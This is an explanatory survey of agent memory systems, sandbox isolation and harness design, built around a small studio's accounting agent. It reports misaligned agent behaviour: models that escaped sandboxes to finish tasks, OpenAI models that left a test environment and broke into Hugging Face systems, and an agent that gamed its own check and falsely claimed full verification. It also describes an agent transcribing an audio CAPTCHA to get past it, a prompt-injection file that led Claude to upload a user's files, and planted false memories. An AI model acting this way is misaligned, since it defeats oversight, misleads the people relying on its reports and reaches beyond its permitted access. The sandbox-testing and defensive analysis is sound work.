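Answering questions about past runs is easier than using them to act. In *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) test how well agents use past runs to act with MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks, each split into an average of 6.9 subtasks that the agent handles in separate sessions. In a shopping task, the agent might buy a camera body in the first session and have to recall the model when it chooses a lens in the next. In other tasks, the agent adds travellers to a group trip one by one, narrows a web search with a new condition each time, or proves a result in mathematics or physics from earlier steps.

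Average success ranged from 9% to 20% across all models and memory systems. The agents in the following results all used the same small GPT-5-series model.

| What carries over between sessions | Average success | Time per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| The full history, placed in the context | 16% | 74 s |
| Memory systems (five tested) | 12–14% | 99–133 s |
| Search over past sessions (four methods) | 17–20% | 90–107 s |

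The averages give the five task sets equal weight, although the physics set has only 20 tasks. Solving one more physics task raises the average by one point, so the small gaps in the table don't establish a ranking. The results for each set are more informative. In web search, where the history of one task averages 122,000 tokens, the agent succeeded on 6% of tasks with the full history and 28% with BM25 word search over past sessions. In shopping, the agent with the full history completed 58% of the subtasks but only 1% of the complete tasks. No agent completed any of the group trips.

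He and colleagues also found that when a task needed an exact detail, such as an intermediate result or a time slot, search over past sessions performed better than memory systems that condense heavily. Current models would probably score much higher than the small ones in this test, but a better model still can't recover a detail that the memory system has discarded.

### Twelve memory systems compared

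Most memory systems come with results from tests that their developers chose. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on the same workloads, along with embedding search and a plain long context, in which the model reads the history directly. No system did best on every workload. Zep, which uses a graph, had the highest accuracy on questions about facts scattered over many sessions, at 48.0%. MemOS, which combines several kinds of store, had the highest exact-match rate on questions about long conversations, at only 11.5%.

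On chains of database operations, where each step depends on the state left by earlier ones, a plain long context had the most exact matches, at 48.2%, while MemoChat, which keeps structured notes in the context, completed the most tasks, at 55.4%. But in a test with documents of increasing length, the long context's accuracy fell from 42.6% on short documents to 19.0% on medium ones, while SimpleMem, which combines several search methods, stayed at about 35%.

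Memory systems that gave better answers often took much longer. Zhou and colleagues added the time for building the store to the time for each query. LightMem, a lightweight system, took 3.7 seconds per query and scored 48 on a combined scale of answer quality. Cognee and Zep, which maintain graphs, took 117 and 155 seconds and scored above 84. MemTree, which groups texts in a tree and updates only the branch that changes, scored 63.5 and took 15.9 seconds. The time depended mainly on how much of the store the system had to reorganise for each new record.

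Choosing a memory system for the studio's agent would be easy, because a few hundred clients and a year of short notes might fit in one file that the agent could read in full. A specialised store is worth using when the history is too long to read in full and the questions need facts from several places in it.

### Errors that need no attacker

Facts go out of date, and many systems handle this badly. Zhou and colleagues tested questions whose answer had changed during the history. Zep's answers contained the correct text 44.4% of the time, Cognee's 37.8%, the plain long context's 20.0% and Mem0's 15.6%. All the scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests there were only 45 questions and that Zep beat Cognee by three. The gap between the graph systems and simple fact lists is large enough to take seriously. A graph can attach the new value to the same entity and mark the old one invalid.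 A list of separate facts gains another entry unless the system finds the old one and overwrites it.

Other errors occur when a system condenses what it saves. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of LightMem that stored the user's words either unchanged or as a summary. On one test of facts from many sessions, 26.0% of answers contained the correct text with the original words, compared with 11.7% with summaries. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined single memories made from pages that web agents had visited. The same model answered each question with and without the memory, and the model that wrote the memory never saw the question. Original page text helped more than summaries or structured records, even when the total context length was the same.

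Retrieval added to the loss. When Yang and colleagues searched for pages that contained an answer, only 40% of those pages appeared in the top ten results. Adding an unrelated memory, a random page from the same websites, turned 14.5% of correct answers into wrong ones and 11.8% of wrong answers into correct ones. Yang and colleagues also found that moving a memory within the context could change an answer, so part of this effect is general instability in the model.

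A third failure arises when an agent saves its own recollections. The agent retrieves an old fact and uses it in a conversation, and the memory system then stores that conversation, creating another copy of the fact. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, measured this effect in four memory systems with 190 questions. They planted an outdated answer to each question, which the system either stored once, retrieved six times without saving anything, or retrieved six times, saving a reworded copy each time. In all three conditions, the system then received the same verified correction.

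With DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the answers, accuracy was 98% when the store held the old answer only once, however often the agent had read it. When the store also held six copies of the old answer, accuracy was between 64% and 68%, depending on the memory system. The original and its copies competed with the correction for at most five places in the context. A model that sees four matching records and one that contradicts them cannot tell that the four came from the same source. The old answer's share of the search results hardly changed over 30 further queries that saved nothing to the store.

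Li and colleagues reduced the problem by labelling each record with its original source. Their method admits one record per source, excludes sources that a verified correction has replaced, and tells the model to rely on the correction. Averaged over the histories with and without copies, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0%. When the correction was missing or unreliable, accuracy fell from 37.8% to 21.2% because the method withheld the old records and had nothing sound to replace them with. Since Li and colleagues planted the outdated answers themselves, the study can't show how often memory echo arises in ordinary use.

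### How memory extends what an agent can do

Memory lets an agent carry out longer sequences of actions, although the only new actions it adds are reading and writing the store. The studio's agent can list invoices, search the mailbox and send email with or without memory. If a client promises on 3 December to pay by the 15th, an agent that saved the promise can check the accounts on the 16th and write again if the client hasn't paid. An agent without memory would have to find the promise in the mailbox, and it might have no reason to look.

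An agent can also carry learned workflows into later sessions. After one failed attempt, it might note that the accounting site hides credit notes behind a filter, and apply the filter from then on. Such a note is close to a skill the agent writes for itself, and it needs the same testing. Wu and colleagues found that many of their questions could be answered only from failed runs, so a system that saves only successes would lose some of the most useful lessons.

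Memory seems to help most with facts that are specific to one workplace and hard to rediscover. Yang and colleagues found no measurable effect from memories on software repair or scientific programming, even in their original form. The test was small, with 40 usable comparisons for software repair. One possible explanation is that an agent repairing software can read the code, while the studio's agent can't tell from an invoice that a client always pays after a phone call.

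Errors stored in memory also persist across sessions. If the agent wrongly records that a client disputes a bill, every later session may avoid asking that client for payment, and the debt grows even if the model makes no further mistakes. A false record planted by an attacker persists in the same way.

A shared store can also let information pass between sessions that the owner meant to keep apart. Suppose one session can read the accounts but has no email tool, and another can send email but can't open the accounts. If the first saves clients' bank details to memory and the second retrieves them, the agent can send those details to anyone. An owner who checked each session's tools separately would not see this risk.

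## What sandboxes let an agent do and what they keep it from doing

The studio's payment-matching script could run on the owner's laptop, where it could reach tax records and saved passwords, or in a sandbox that holds a copy of the payment records and little else. In the sandbox, the agent can install a text-matching library, run the script on last year's ledger, find that it crashes on an empty reference, and fix the bug. If a faulty command deletes every file, the harness discards the sandbox and starts another from the same copy.

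A sandbox gives an agent the disk space, processing power and software that make a shell useful, and it stops a bad command from damaging anything outside. A developer can let an agent run hundreds of commands unsupervised if the worst outcome is a ruined copy of the files. Whether that is the worst outcome depends on how hard the sandbox is to escape and what the agent can reach from inside it.

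### Four kinds of isolation

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

The lightest kind of sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary programs on the host, the machine underneath the sandbox, while the host's kernel blocks any request that breaks a set of rules. Claude Code's sandbox works this way on a user's own computer, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar sandbox that adds about 5 milliseconds to each command. But the program still uses the host's kernel. A bug in any system call that the rules permit could let hostile code take over the machine, and rules loose enough for every program to work permit most calls, according to gVisor's introduction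 to its security design.

A container gives the agent its own list of running programs and its own set of files, which come from a template called an image. The agent can install and delete software without changing the host's. But containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out. Someone also has to build and update the images. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a trivial command took about 44 times as long in Docker, the best-known container system, as in Sandlock. A database in Docker handled about 76% as many requests as it did with no isolation.

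gVisor, an open-source system, puts its own substitute for the Linux kernel between a container and the host. If a program asks for its process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. An attacker would have to break both gVisor and the host's kernel, which have no code in common. Programs that need a Linux feature missing from the substitute don't work, and work that relies heavily on files or the network runs more slowly. gVisor's *Production guide* puts the cost for pure computation at little or nothing. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare setting, reports that sequential file reads were 20–40% slower and that each new network connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds. Each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice.

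A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. It shares only the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, with the host. Code that took over the inner kernel would still have to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that Amazon's cloud runs customers' code in microVMs. Each microVM has to boot a kernel and reserve memory. The isolation also makes it harder to monitor what runs inside. Companies that tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, asked why their security software couldn't inspect it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the whole virtual machine appears to that software as one opaque program.

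| Kind of isolation | Shared with the host | Approximate start-up time | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits (Sandlock) | Kernel, and any files the rules allow | 6 ms | Rules must fit each program |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel | 300 ms | Images to build and update |
| Container with its own system-call layer (gVisor) | A small, restricted part of the kernel | 200 ms | Some programs fail, and file work slows |
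| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Hardware and hypervisor | 100 ms | Reserved memory, and no view from outside |

The times come from Wang and Zheng, who tested only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the other two times are rough. They recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers, even though their own product is a process sandbox.

Speed is rarely a good reason to choose weaker isolation for an agent, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. *Airlock* (2026) compared OpenClaw running in a single virtual machine with a design that split its components across two. Local work took a third longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but the whole task took only 7% longer.

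### Setting up takes longer than starting

Installing software usually takes far longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three Python packages, none of them stored on the host. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. They found that restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's state, with one of the packages already in memory took between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds.

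Developers can't always prepare the right snapshot, because the agent decides what it needs as it works. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, agents imported new packages after their first turn. One agent began by classifying the sentiment of product reviews and later needed more packages to plot the reviews and group them by topic. Readie keeps a small set of shared snapshots, based on the packages that about 15,000 scripts used, and picks the quickest one for each new script. This made start-up 3 to 22 times faster than with other methods using the same storage.

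Setup also discourages people from using sandboxes. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 ran them in a sandbox, while 35 had never done so. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting everything up from scratch, and seven found sharing files hard or slow. The survey was informal, and sandbox use may well be lower among programmers generally, because a third of the respondents worked in security.

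### Files, network addresses and credentials

Isolation makes it hard for an agent to break out of a sandbox, but the agent may not need to break out to cause harm. A microVM with the owner's whole disk attached and an open internet connection would protect the studio's records less than a simple process sandbox that has access to only one folder and no network connection.

A developer makes a folder available inside a sandbox by mounting it, and can limit what the agent does there. Cowork offers read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The studio could mount its invoices read-only and give the agent write access to a folder of drafts. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM for coding agents, mounts the current folder with full access, so the agent can edit or delete anything in it. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the link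 before it checks whether the path is permitted.

Claude Code's sandbox sends all network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file limits and network limits only work together. An agent with open network access could send out private keys, and an agent with unrestricted file access could change the system's settings and get itself a network connection. By default, Claude Code's sandbox allows reading, limits writing to the project folder and denies network access, so only the network limit stops the agent from sending out a file it has read.

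Any program in a sandbox can look for the credentials stored there, including a package the agent just installed. *Tracekit Box* avoids this by giving the virtual machine only a placeholder. A proxy on the host swaps the real password or key into the agent's requests, but only for exact addresses and in one part of the request, and removes it from any response. Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, does something similar for Git, the system programmers use to share code. The sandbox holds a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing its changes to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and forwards them.

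### Fetching a package without leaking data

Suppose the studio's agent needs a text-matching library that the sandbox lacks. Without network access, the agent can't install it and has to write its own version or give up. Opening the network would let the agent install the library, but it would also allow a command that uploads the client list.

Many developers let an agent connect only to a list of permitted addresses. In some of its coding tests, Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks network access except for requests to package registries, the public sites that host software libraries. A proxy enforces this rule, which Cursor calls a best-effort control. This gives the agent less access than the whole internet, but installing a package usually means running code that strangers wrote.

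An address on the list can also be used in ways the developer didn't intend. Cowork's proxy permitted traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without the model. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because they were going to an approved address. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that rejects any request without the session's own token.

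Anthropic had written in 2025 that Claude Code's sandbox ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The Cowork case involved a different product, but it shows why that claim is too strong for any sandbox with a permitted address. Anthropic now recommends treating permission to reach a domain as permission to use every function the domain offers. Rules on the type and path of each request can narrow that permission, for example by allowing downloads from a site but refusing uploads to it. For encrypted traffic, the proxy first needs a way to read the request.

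The host can also limit network access to the steps that need it. Installing packages requires the network, but the tests that follow usually don't. Sandlock can notify the host when a new program starts, so the host can withdraw network access as soon as the agent moves from installing to testing. If the agent then needed another package, it would have to ask for access again. Developers can avoid this for predictable jobs, such as the studio's monthly matching, by preparing the packages in advance.

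### Keeping the harness outside the sandbox

In the first version of Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, the harness, its log and the model's code all shared one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker only had to plant instructions that got the model to read the credentials stored next to its code. If the container failed, the whole session was lost.

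Anthropic then separated the harness, the sandbox and the log. The harness runs outside the sandbox and uses it like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and receiving text in return. The log of everything that has happened is stored outside both. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced a similar split in April for its kit for building agents. OpenAI advises developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft, and to keep credentials away from the machine that runs model-written code. Developers write a manifest that describes the files, output folders and cloud storage the sandbox should contain, and they can move this manifest from one sandbox provider to another.

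Under Anthropic's design, a run for the studio would start with the model outputting a command to run the matching script. The harness passes the command to the sandbox, which holds the payment records but no passwords. The script prints three payments that it couldn't match, and the model then calls the tool that looks up a customer in the accounts. A proxy receives this call, fetches the studio's login from a separate vault, queries the accounting service and returns the customer's details. Neither the sandbox nor the harness holds the login.

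The split also let agents start responding sooner. Sessions used to wait for a container before the model could produce anything, even if they never ran code. Now the harness requests a container only when the model needs one. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

The vault protects the login, but the agent can still do anything the proxy will do for it. If the studio connects the email tool, a planted instruction can still get an email sent. Some tools also run outside the sandbox, as tools from external servers do in Codex. Anthropic moved Cowork's harness out of its virtual machine so that a crash inside the machine would no longer freeze the product, and it moved locally installed MCP servers out too. Those servers now run directly on the user's computer, with the same access as the user's other programs.

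### Resuming a lost run

A long job is likely to outlast some of the machines it runs on. If the log is outside the sandbox, the harness reports a failed container to the model as an ordinary tool error, and the model can request a new one. If the harness crashes, another copy reads the log and continues from the last event.

The log records what the agent did, but the files it made were in the lost container. OpenAI's kit takes snapshots of the sandbox and can restore the latest one in a fresh container. Suppose the studio's agent is sorting a year of payments, the harness takes a snapshot after step 150, and the container fails at step 170. The new container has the files from step 150, while the log describes 20 more steps. The model needs to be told about the gap, or it may look for a spreadsheet that no longer exists. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that tells the agent which state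 it has returned to and how earlier attempts turned out.

More frequent snapshots make the gap smaller. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports a method that saves a sandbox's files and memory in about 11 milliseconds, while the model is generating its next output, and restores them in about 2 milliseconds. At that speed, a harness could take a snapshot at every step. It could also let the agent test a risky change and go back if it fails, or copy one state into several sandboxes and try a different fix in each.

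Restoring a snapshot undoes only what happened inside the sandbox. If the studio's agent emailed a reminder at step 160, the files restored from step 150 may still list it as unsent, so the harness should check the log before repeating any action outside the sandbox.

### Fewer approval requests

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands and every change to a file. Inside the sandbox, it runs commands without asking and notifies the user only when it tries to go beyond the sandbox's boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut approval requests by 84%.

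That figure counts permission requests, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful commands got through before and after. The case for fewer requests is that people approve carelessly when they see too many. The remaining requests should also be the ones that matter most, because each concerns something outside the sandbox.

### How memory and time limits change test scores

A sandbox can also limit an agent by capping its computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no cap, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

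Two things caused the rise. With strict enforcement, the system killed any container that briefly exceeded its memory limit, and errors of this kind made 5.8% of tasks fail. At three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but success hardly changed, since most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4, because the extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit.

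The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that need less memory, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Time limits also affect scores. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that lifting both the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised pass rates by about 5 to 10 points across models, mostly through a handful of tasks that had kept running out of time. In 2025 Terminal-Bench's maintainers withdrew a leaderboard score after the company behind it had allowed 30 minutes for every task, when most had a five-minute limit (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the entrants used matching setups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 reset each task's resources using Anthropic's method and gave every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely exceed.

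Sandboxes that share a machine can distort results even when their official limits match. Providers have a strong reason to pack them together, because a sandbox sits mostly idle while the model generates text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, calculated that processors and memory made up 16% of the total cost of running GPT-6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 74% for the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. If several agents start heavy work at once, each gets less than its share. An agent may then time a program on six processor cores instead of ten and wrongly conclude that its last change made the program slower. TideSand delays a tool call until enough capacity is free, which looks to the agent like a slow model response. It ran 3.8 to 10 times as many tasks on the same hardware as a system that reserved a full share for each sandbox, while keeping the timings accurate.

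### Testing the sandbox against the model inside it

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models left their test environment during a security evaluation in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer therefore has to test a sandbox with the models that will run inside it to know whether it will contain them.

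Ordinary checks confirm that each of a sandbox's rules works as written. Wang and Zheng ran ten on Sandlock, such as trying to read a forbidden folder or connect to an address not on the allowed list, and the sandbox behaved correctly every time. But an agent working on a hard task may try hundreds of routes, including some that no rule covers. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, though nobody had asked them to. It says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding such routes. A sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's, so the developer has to test the sandbox again with each new model, using the tools, network settings and running time that the model will have in use.

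Anthropic's experience also suggests looking for weaknesses in custom parts first. The widely used parts of its sandboxes, such as the hypervisors and gVisor, proved dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. The design studio can't run tests like these, but it can use a standard sandbox with no custom additions and mount only copies of files that it could accept losing or seeing published.

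## How much the harness adds when the model stays the same

A sandbox limits the damage a failed command can do, but the agent still has to notice the failure and recover from it. If the studio's agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, it succeeds only about 37% of the time over 100 steps (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37) and about 13% over 200.

If p is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and n is the number of steps, then

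P(success) = (1 − p(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (p) and 80% of those errors are repaired (r), only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the agent completes 82% of its 100-step jobs. Repairing 80% of errors therefore helps as much as using a model that makes one-fifth as many.

The formula treats errors as independent and equally serious, which real errors aren't. A mistyped folder name wastes one step, while a misread instruction can spoil everything after it. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares seven harnesses on 300 office and programming tasks, and 403 of its 1,400 sampled runs with full marks contained at least one error. Many errors do no lasting harm, but the longer a job runs, the more it depends on repairing errors.

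### Tests, retries and rollback

A test compares the agent's work with something already known, such as last year's settled ledger. A retry repeats an action that failed because of a temporary problem, such as a dropped connection. If the action is safe to repeat, the harness can retry it without involving the model. A rollback returns the files to an earlier snapshot when a change made things worse. All three depend on the harness or the model detecting that something went wrong.

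In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in two open-source harnesses, OpenHands and Pi. They coded 192 signs of failure and the agent's response to each. The model started 180 of the responses itself. In 133 cases it diagnosed the problem or wrote a targeted fix, and this worked 116 times. These counts are evidence against classing error recovery as a property of the harness, as Zhang and colleagues do, because in these runs the harness reported the failures and the model repaired them.

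A model can't respond to a problem if the harness never reports it. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image using the editor GIMP. Its script left out the command that closes GIMP, so the program never exited. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. When Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, another harness, the command hit a 300-second limit and the harness returned a timeout message. Kimi worked out which command was missing, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and finished in 11 minutes. The recovery was partly luck because the file already existed, but 34 Pi runs on two benchmarks ended in a command that never returned.

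A harness can also end a run too soon. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending a file edit without the text to insert, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. openJiuwen handles a different interruption, a response cut short by the output limit, by keeping the partial reasoning and asking the model to continue. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

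### Checks that agents design for themselves

Agents are much worse at judging whether they have finished. Kimi with openJiuwen failed 45 of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in the study. It ended 35 of those failures with a final report, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every requirement. This agent's reports of success are therefore weak evidence that it succeeded. The count doesn't show how often such checks catch mistakes, because Li and colleagues reviewed only failed tasks.

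One task was to design a chip for an 8-bit games console. The chip's video output had to match a hidden reference exactly. The agent couldn't see the reference, so it built its own model of the console to compare against. Real repairs cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold. The agent then removed the rest by comparing frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the chip's output, and took the resulting zero mismatch as proof that the chip was correct. The openJiuwen harness prompted it to check its work again, and it spent seven more turns on the same comparison. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In DeepSeek's harness, DSH, the same language model fixed the remaining defect and passed. openJiuwen sent its reminder on 54 of the 63 tasks, but the reminder didn't decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues read, probably because it gave the language model no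 new evidence.

Checking outputs against each other has a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5.6 Luna collected applicants' documents. One applicant had sent a revised CV and a declaration that was still valid. In a harness called Hermes, the agent downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. Its later checks of the saved files all passed because the register, the archive and the reminder agreed. In Goose, another harness, the same model kept both documents. The studio's agent would make this kind of mistake if it checked its reminder letters against its own list of debts without rechecking the bank records.

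Running real tests seems to help. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving a software repair task, with the model's harness, the programming language and the length of the run held constant. The link may be only partly causal, because an agent close to a solution has more reason to run a final test.

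Prompts that keep an agent working can also lead it to do things that many website owners and users would not want, and benchmark scores can hide this. GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA while working in three different harnesses, and each time it stopped and asked the user to complete it. Pi and DSH ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen twice sent a standard message telling the model to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA to get past it, and received full marks.

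### The claim that the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that when models have similar ability, the harness often affects performance on long tasks more than the model does. Part of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one shared harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. However, different teams built these harnesses with different amounts of effort, so readers can't tell from the leaderboards which features made the difference.

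A controlled experiment tested each of three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Every combination of model and harness attempted each task twice, with at most 50 steps per attempt.

- The minimal harness kept the whole conversation in the context and had no retries or checks.
- The improved harness summarised older steps, searched them when needed, shortened the tool definitions and retried failed tools up to three times.
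- The full harness also had the model check itself at every step, validated its output, detected repeated actions and could roll back to a saved state.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and, in the last row and column, the variances.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
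| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's three scores average 58.17, so their distances from the mean are −5.67, −1.67 and 7.33. The squares are 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, which average 29.56. The same calculation along a row measures how much the models differ within one harness. The variance across harnesses averages 18.48 and the variance across models averages 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

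Model rankings also changed with the harness. GLM-5.1 trailed Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points in the improved harness but led it by 5 points in the full one. Zhang and colleagues count six such reversals in nine possible comparisons.

### Why the ratio of 7.8 overstates the case

The design of the experiment made a high ratio likely. Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. This fits their claim, which covers only models of similar ability, but it also made the ratio's denominator bound to be small. The ratio therefore doesn't help someone choose between a weak model and a strong one.

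The minimal harness was deliberately bare, and its runs often reached a plausible fix but then used up their 50 steps or lost track of earlier findings in an unedited history. Excluding it lowers the average harness variance to 9.0 and raises the average model variance to 2.7, so the ratio of harness to model variance drops to 3.3. For Kimi K2.6, the full harness beat the improved one by only 1.5 points.

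The reversals in model ranking are weak evidence because the gaps between the best and worst model in each harness were only 2.5 to 5 points. A score of about 58% from 200 independent runs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and two runs on the same 100 tasks give less information than that. Repeating the runs moved no score by more than a point, which suggests that the results are stable for these tasks, but another 100 tasks could easily put the models in a different order. The rise in the average score from 53.2% in the minimal harness to 63.2% in the full one is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

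### Comparisons between finished harnesses

Differences in success are usually smaller when researchers compare harnesses that people use in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in February 2026 on whether its simple harnesses understate what models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In METR's simplest harness, ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Triframe also has copies of the model give advice, propose options and rate them before each action.

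Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same time horizon in Claude Code as in ReAct. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

Claude Code and Codex might add more in ordinary use than in METR's test, because they are mostly for people who check in as the work proceeds, and METR's tasks run without a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Both models tested are also a year or more old, although METR had found no major gains in its earlier checks with other models.

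Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software repair tasks. One harness, mini-swe-agent, has a shell as its only tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6% of the tasks depending on the harness, and Kimi K3 solved between 96.0% and 97.7%. The weakest model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode.

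The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The remaining 65% is mostly variation between individual runs. Some of it may also come from certain combinations of model and harness suiting particular tasks. That effect can't be separated from variation between runs because each combination had only one counted attempt per task.

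These percentages aren't directly comparable to the ratio of 7.8, which compares average scores and leaves out variation from the tasks and from chance in single runs. Applying Zhang and colleagues' method to the nine scores in Dan and colleagues' experiment gives an average variance of about 3.7 across harnesses and 16.8 across models, more than four times as much. But most of that gap comes from Inkling. With only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both variances are below 0.5 and roughly equal. The scores were also so high that no harness had much room to improve them.

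A third comparison, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found larger differences in token use than in success rate. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Even that 8-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance with only 50 tasks. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

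Differences in how the harnesses count tokens probably inflate the 40-fold figure. Goose's total with Qwen averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, but a harness that resends the whole prompt at every step should use several times that. Yao and colleagues measured the same two harnesses across ten models and found averages of 331,000 tokens per task for OpenCode and 249,000 for Goose, a ratio of 1.3.

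Smaller cost gaps appear in several studies and seem more reliable. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much per task in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, and earned full marks less often. A company choosing between two harnesses with similar success rates could therefore pay twice as much with one as with the other.

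### What separates a bare harness from a competent one

Replacing a bare harness with a competent one can raise a model's score by ten points or more, while the best harnesses differ from each other by a few. With a bare harness, the model can run out of steps, lose earlier findings or submit work that breaks something else. Once a harness keeps the relevant history available, reports failures in time to fix them and allows enough steps, a strong model does most of the remaining work itself.

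A harness doesn't need many tools to reach that level. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 in a harness with only a shell, and it solved 69.7%. Codex, an elaborate commercial harness, reached 71.9%. The two other ready-made harnesses did worse than the shell alone, with Terminus-2 at 62.9% and OpenCode at 47.2%, so the number of features is a poor guide to performance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, suggest that these terminal tasks need little beyond a shell and a basic prompt. They allowed the same shell-only harness 300 turns per task, six times the limit in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

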